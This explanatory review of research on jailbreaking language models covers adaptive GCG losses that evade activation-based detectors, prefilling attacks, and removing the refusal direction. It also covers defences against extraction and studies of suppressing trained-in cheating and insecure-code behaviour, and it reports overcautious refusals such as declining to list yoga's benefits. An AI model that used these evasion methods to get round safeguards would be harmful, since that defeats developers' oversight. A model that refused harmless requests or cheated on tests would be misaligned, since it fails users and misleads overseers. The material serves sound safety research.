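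Paraphrasing had worked well against GCG on Vicuna, but it lowered the fixed-prompt rate on Qwen only to 31.3%, because these requests were already in ordinary language. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that paraphrasing raised attack success on Mistral-7B, but the test used only one reply per prompt, so the increase may be due to chance.

The instructions added to the prompt caused most of the layered defence's false refusals. The check on the reply caused only 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. The check also cut the fixed-prompt success rate on Qwen from 18.3% to 9.7%. A version with fewer added instructions might therefore cause fewer false refusals.

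### Detectors that read activations

To adapt GCG to a detector, a tester can add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{evasion}}$$

The first term falls as the affirmative opening becomes more likely, and the second falls as the detector rates the prompt as more harmless. The tester chooses $\lambda$ to balance the two.

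In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked four existing detectors this way, with each set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. The detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the adapted prompts. The researchers' own detector, MTK, tracks how close a prompt's activations are to those of known harmless prompts at each layer. It caught 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna.

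They also tested the detectors on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods. SelfDefend, which uses a language model as the detector, flagged 55% of these prompts but only 4% of ordinary ones. MTK flagged 2%, helped by similar prompts in its reference set. Giving such prompts to the other detectors usually reduced false alarms, but often made them miss more attacks.

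The paper introducing JBShield, another detector based on activations, reported no successful attacks on Llama 3 8B in some tests, including tests with a modified GCG loss. Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a better loss in *Revisiting JBShield*, and their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in the strongest setting. Against their replacement detector, the best attack they could design succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

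So JBShield had already passed a test against an adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. The good results for MTK and for Derya and Sunar's detector also come from attacks by their own developers, so other researchers need to try to break these defences.

### Defences against extraction

Developers can reduce leaks of memorised text before, during or after training. Before training, they can remove repeated documents (deduplication). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists deduplication among the company's data-cleaning methods. The Enron tests suggest this should help, because the models mostly revealed addresses that appeared many times in the training data. But removing exact copies isn't enough, because the same address can appear in many different messages.

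Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training algorithm $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. In practice, developers limit each record's influence on every update to the weights and add random noise. Suppose a model trained without Tilda Kettle's address would produce it once in a million replies to some prompt. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, a model trained with the address would produce it at most 2.7 times in a million.

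This limit holds for every prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Enforcing it takes extra computation and makes the model less accurate, especially on rare facts. The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each document is a record and the address appears in 50 documents, the factor of 2.7 becomes $e^{50}$, which offers no useful protection.

An output filter compares replies with the training data and blocks long matches. It can block legitimate quotations, and small changes to the text can defeat exact matching. For example, most of the longest book passages that Liu and colleagues extracted matched web copies only after the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation. A filter leaves the memorised text in the weights, so it can't protect a model that people run on their own computers. Blocking a single known attack, as OpenAI apparently did with word repetition,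 protects even less.

### What developers now measure

Anthropic releases its strongest model as Claude Fable for general use and as Claude Mythos for approved users. Fable has extra classifiers for dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic combines these with safety training, access controls and monitoring after the fact. It sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin should let fewer dangerous requests through but causes more false refusals.

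In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable. Its safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Usage figures can be a poor guide to false refusals. When Fable's classifiers block a request, a less capable model can answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic figure that over 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such fallback. Most users may never ask about biology or security, so the fallback rate could be much higher for people who work in those fields. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the range of blocked biology questions as sometimes comically broad. Anthropic later changed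 the biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic has also proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could find it. A jailbreak that helps a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

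An attack can therefore succeed under HarmBench's rule and still not count on Anthropic's scale. When outsiders reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic (2026) replied that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. The company retrained the classifier anyway. In another case, SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a hacker's claim of a jailbreak, arguing that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Outside testers need to know the company's definition of a jailbreak before they start.

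The separate classifiers seem to make universal jailbreaks rare. Anthropic reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's classifiers without finding one. Successful prompts can also be specific to one system. Bayoumi and colleagues tried each prompt that had beaten a defended Qwen once on Llama with the same defence, and only 7% worked.

Accounts and monitoring make attacks harder in a way that offline tests leave out, since a company can suspend someone who makes hundreds of suspicious requests. These measures also affect ordinary users, who must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5.

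### The order of a sound evaluation

1. **State the attacker.** Describe the attacker's goal, access and knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.
2. **Confirm that the attack works without the defence.** Bayoumi and colleagues set aside AdvBench and JailbreakBench because their plain requests succeeded only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time on undefended models, which left nothing for a defence to improve.
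3. **Adapt the attack.** Run it against the complete system, including any check on the reply, and use at least two unrelated methods. Then read the successful replies. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, without really defeating the defence.
4. **Measure the cost to ordinary users.** Test everyday requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, with and without the defence. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a defended model refused 0.74% of prompts on standard benchmarks but 15.56% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. The undefended model already refused 12.22% of the latter, so the defence added only about 3 points.
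5. **Report the budget.** Give the number of attempts, queries and restarts, the computing time and any human effort, and show how success changes as the budget grows. Bayoumi and colleagues' eight full runs took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, so even a small team can afford a basic adaptive test.

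## Why alignment training leaves behaviour within reach of a prompt

When a prompt brings back behaviour that a developer tried to remove, people often conclude that training only hid it. They reason that the output appeared and the prompt did not supply it, so the model kept the capacity to produce it. Each of these steps can fail, and how easily depends on the kind of behaviour.

### From an output to a claim about training

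The first step depends on how replies are scored. A reply in which the model agrees to help but offers nothing useful is evidence that the refusal failed, but not that the model can do the task.

The second step is weakest for short answers, which a prompt can contain or a long search can find by luck, so tests of unlearning need to run the same search on a model that never learned the answer. The step is much safer for refusals when one suffix works on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 requests to Llama 2, and it also worked on 84 of 100 new ones. The details in those 84 answers must have come from the model, because the search never used the new requests and 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry only about 300 bits, far too few for that many detailed answers.

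The third step is ambiguous, because a model can keep a stored answer or only the skills to construct one. An assistant that can write limericks and knows which words are rude can write a rude limerick about a teapot, even if it never saw one in training. A developer couldn't remove that ability without damaging skills that users want. Long passages of memorised text are different, because no general skill would let a model reconstruct thousands of words exactly.

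The reverse argument, that a model has lost a capacity because a prompt failed to elicit it, is even weaker. The GPT-3.5 chat model completed only 3.5% of the strings it was known to have memorised, while the instruction-tuned version completed 75%.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes alignment as reweighting, in which outputs that were possible before training become less likely but stay possible. This is true but not very informative, because a language model gives every string some probability, including strings unlike any training text. It is more useful to ask how much prompting it takes to make a rare behaviour likely.

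### A bound on the length of the prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, answer that question for an idealised model. They score the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

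The weight $\alpha$ measures how common the bad part is before any prompt. The theorem needs three conditions:

- $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
- The average score of the bad part is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad part, each new sentence is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, and the logarithm of the ratio averages more than $\beta$.

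Then, for any small $\varepsilon$, some prompt brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. A prompt of this length is enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The unit is sentences, not tokens, because $\beta$ measures the difference per sentence.

With $\beta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the three logarithms are 13.8, 4.6 and 1.4, which gives about 20 sentences. With $\alpha = 10^{-12}$, the first becomes 27.6 and the total about 34. Training that makes the behaviour a million times rarer therefore adds only about 14 sentences to the prompt.

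The growth is this slow because every sentence of the prompt changes the weights of the two parts. After a prompt $s$, the weight of the bad part is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}}$$

Suppose the rude part of a polite assistant starts with a weight of one in a million, and $\beta$ is 1. Each rude sentence in the prompt typically multiplies the odds of the rude part by about 2.7. After 14 sentences the odds are roughly even, and after 20 they are about 485 to 1 in its favour.

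Other safeguards increase the prompt length needed but don't rule out such a prompt. If the developer samples $n$ replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the bound on prompt length grows by $(\log n)/\beta$, or 4.6 sentences for 100 replies when $\beta$ is 1. If a safety instruction comes first, the extra length needed grows roughly in proportion to the instruction's length.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable as a stand-in and used sentences it wrote as prompts. They estimated that about three sentences would give the bad part as much weight as the good part, and the chat model began to misbehave after a similar number of sentences. A default safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

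The same experiment gave a $\beta$ about five times smaller for the base model. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that alignment may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. The second effect shortens the prompt needed to elicit the bad behaviour. Suppose training lowers $\alpha$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-10}$ and raises $\beta$ from 1 to 5. The behaviour becomes a hundred million times rarer, yet the bound on prompt length falls from 10.6 sentences to 5.8.

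### Limits of the theorem

The mixture condition is easy to satisfy, since anyone can divide a model's distribution on paper, for example by the sources of its training text. The other conditions are harder to meet. The bad part must stay bad after every possible prompt, and the difference between the parts must persist however long the text becomes, although a weaker version of the theorem allows it to shrink slowly. Chat models also have markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so a model can learn to reply politely to a rude user. Twenty rude sentences from the user are then poor evidence that a rude reply comes next.

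The prompts in the proof are also unlike the suffixes that GCG finds. To get rude sentences, the attacker supplies a page of rude sentences, which shows the model what to write. Such a prompt doesn't meet the second step of the argument about retained capacity. The bound is an upper limit on prompt length, so shorter prompts may exist. But the theorem doesn't explain why twenty tokens of gibberish work.

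Even if a prompt exists, an attacker may not be able to find it. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers have no access to the bad part, and suggest using a fine-tuned copy instead. But anyone who can make that copy already has a badly behaved model. An attacker without the weights would have to take the sentences from a different model, and they might not transfer. Carlini and colleagues found with GPT-2 that token searches can also miss prompts known to exist.

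Finally, the theorem covers only the model, whereas a deployed system may also filter inputs. A guard model should easily catch twenty openly abusive sentences. Dutt and colleagues tested filters that choose among or reject candidate replies. The rate of harmful output fell as the filters used more queries but levelled off above zero, which they interpret as a floor that such filters cannot get below. However, they identified harm by keywords, and if that method wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless replies, the measured rate would level off above zero even with a perfect filter.

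### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Experiments on real models give a more direct explanation of why short prompts work. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They compared the next-token probabilities of aligned models with those of their base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the probabilities differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones.

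Suppose a base model, asked for a rude limerick, starts its reply with "Sure" half the time, and after that word completes the limerick with probability 0.9. It then produces the limerick this way with probability 0.45. If training lowers the chance of "Sure" to 0.001 and changes nothing else, that probability falls to 0.0009, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. Anyone who can make the reply start with "Sure" still gets the limerick nine times out of ten. GCG exploits this weakness because its usual target is an affirmative opening.

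The same shortcut can make a model with no safety training refuse. When Qi and colleagues made the Llama 2 base model start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had learned from ordinary text that an apology is rarely followed by the thing refused. Safety training can therefore get good results just by making such openings likely. It also gives the model little practice at refusing after it has started to comply, because people don't write examples of this, and a model that always refuses at once never produces any.

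Qi and colleagues then supplied those examples. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. In a prefilling attack, the tester writes the opening of the model's reply, which is possible with open-weight models and some paid interfaces. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful instructions.

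| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Recovery training nearly stopped prefilling attacks but not GCG, so shallow training explains only part of GCG's success. The improvement against GCG may overstate the protection, because GCG was optimised to produce an affirmative opening, and a model with recovery training can still refuse after one. An attack with a longer target might do better. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the new training.

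Later work also found that the depth of a refusal depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a version that presents the examples in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. The gain extended beyond the opening of the reply: between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary training.

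*ShallowDefend* (2026) delays the decision to answer or refuse until the model has written an assessment of the request. The model differs most from its unaligned version around that decision, and the two then converge. This removes the weakness at the first token, but an attacker could target the decision instead.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces shallow refusals to language models' tendency to stay consistent with the text they have already written, and suggests that this tendency creates weaknesses beyond the opening of a reply. A model may continue a harmful answer even though its activations still contain evidence of the harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. Activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the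 separation improved as the reply grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the reply's own tokens.

### Refusal along one direction

The refusal direction that Ball and colleagues used to study suffixes comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, then removed it from every activation $x$:

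$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length 1. If $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, the activation has a component of 2 along the direction, and removing it leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$.

Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them once the direction was removed. Adding the direction made Gemma 7B decline to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that it might be dangerous.

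This is better evidence of retained capacity than a successful prompt, because the edit supplies no answers. To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues needed only the text of harmful instructions, not examples of compliance. A permanent version of the edit also left most abilities intact. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 79.9% to 79.8%, though its score on a test of common falsehoods fell by 2.3 points.

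Removing the direction doesn't remove every refusal. On HarmBench, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of requests without its default system message but only 22.6% with it. Arditi and colleagues also studied one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix reduced activity along the direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length did not. The adversarial suffix also drew the attention of the most important components away from the request, which fits what Ben-Tov and colleagues later found about GCG suffixes.

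Later tests support the intervention but complicate the explanation. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining hate speech, admitting that a task is impossible or asking for missing information. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it refused. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

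According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. It also reports that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a letter as the answer to WMDP questions suppresses refusal, so a multiple-choice test may bypass a safeguard that works in conversation.

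An attacker can exploit a separation between a model's estimate of harm and its refusals. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, define an ideal model whose refusals depend only on its estimate of how harmful a request is. In any other model, some small change to the input embeddings moves the model towards answering without changing that estimate. They prove that several standard parts of a language model tend to make such changes possible. The attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel the effect without disturbing answers to harmless requests, so safety can conflict with usefulness. Unlike the theory of Wolf and colleagues, this one does not require the model to have a badly behaved part. However, it concerns continuous changes to embeddings, while a real prompt has to consist of tokens.

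### Which suppression lasted

If prompts can recover behaviour because alignment training is shallow, deeper training might prevent it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* by teaching models bad behaviour and then trying to suppress it. One model learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. Another learned to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Most of the tests used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

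They compared several methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on good replies;
- gradient ascent, which makes the bad training examples less probable;
- Prefix-SFT, based on the recovery training of Qi and colleagues, which teaches a fixed correction after a bad start;
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies and favours those scoring above the group's average;
- PEARL, their own method, which adds bad starts to GRPO. It cuts saved examples of misbehaviour at random points, lets the model continue, and rewards continuations that recover.

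To see how long the suppression lasted, they fine-tuned the models on the bad behaviour again. The table shows the share of the insecure-code model's replies that a judge model rated misaligned. GRPO and PEARL began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The first row is GPT-OSS-20B before it had learned the bad behaviour.

| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 bad examples | After 18,000 |
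|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Alignment trained with PEARL clearly lasted best. Its advantage over Prefix-SFT suggests that rewarding a model's own continuations as it practises recovering helps more than training it to imitate a fixed correction. PEARL generated more replies during training than GRPO, but it still did better in a separate comparison with equal numbers. After 18,000 examples, 0.12% of its replies were misaligned, compared with 1.50% for GRPO. PEARL also did better after retraining with other judge models and with a larger set of questions.

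The results for cheating were more mixed. Training GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 examples of cheating brought its cheating rate back up to 21.8% after PEARL and 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, suppression by supervised fine-tuning held up better than suppression by PEARL after 2,000 examples. He and colleagues attribute this to the hint, which gives supervised fine-tuning an obvious pattern to correct. A low cheating rate straight after suppression also didn't reliably show that the suppression would last. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless training on reasoning problems roughly doubled GPT-OSS-20B's rate, from 5.9% to 11.1%.

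Comparison with the original model makes it hard to treat these results as evidence that the behaviour was removed. If suppression had deleted the insecure-code behaviour, the suppressed models should have relearned it about as fast as the original model, which had never learned it. Instead, every suppressed model in the table relearned it more slowly, and the PEARL model hardly relearned it at all. The training must have added resistance to the behaviour, which is useful to a developer, but the underlying capacity could still be intact. He and colleagues also tested durability only by further fine-tuning and did not search for adversarial prompts, so PEARL's resistance to a GCG suffix is unknown. They had also taught the models the bad behaviour shortly before suppressing it, whereas most behaviour that alignment training targets comes from pretraining.

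The stronger evidence for removal comes from the model that Ghosal and colleagues designed for unlearning. Under both GCG and retraining, it behaved much like a model that had never seen the forgotten books. But that design works only for knowledge that the developer sets apart before training, whereas the ability to answer refused requests is spread across skills that the assistant needs for everything else.
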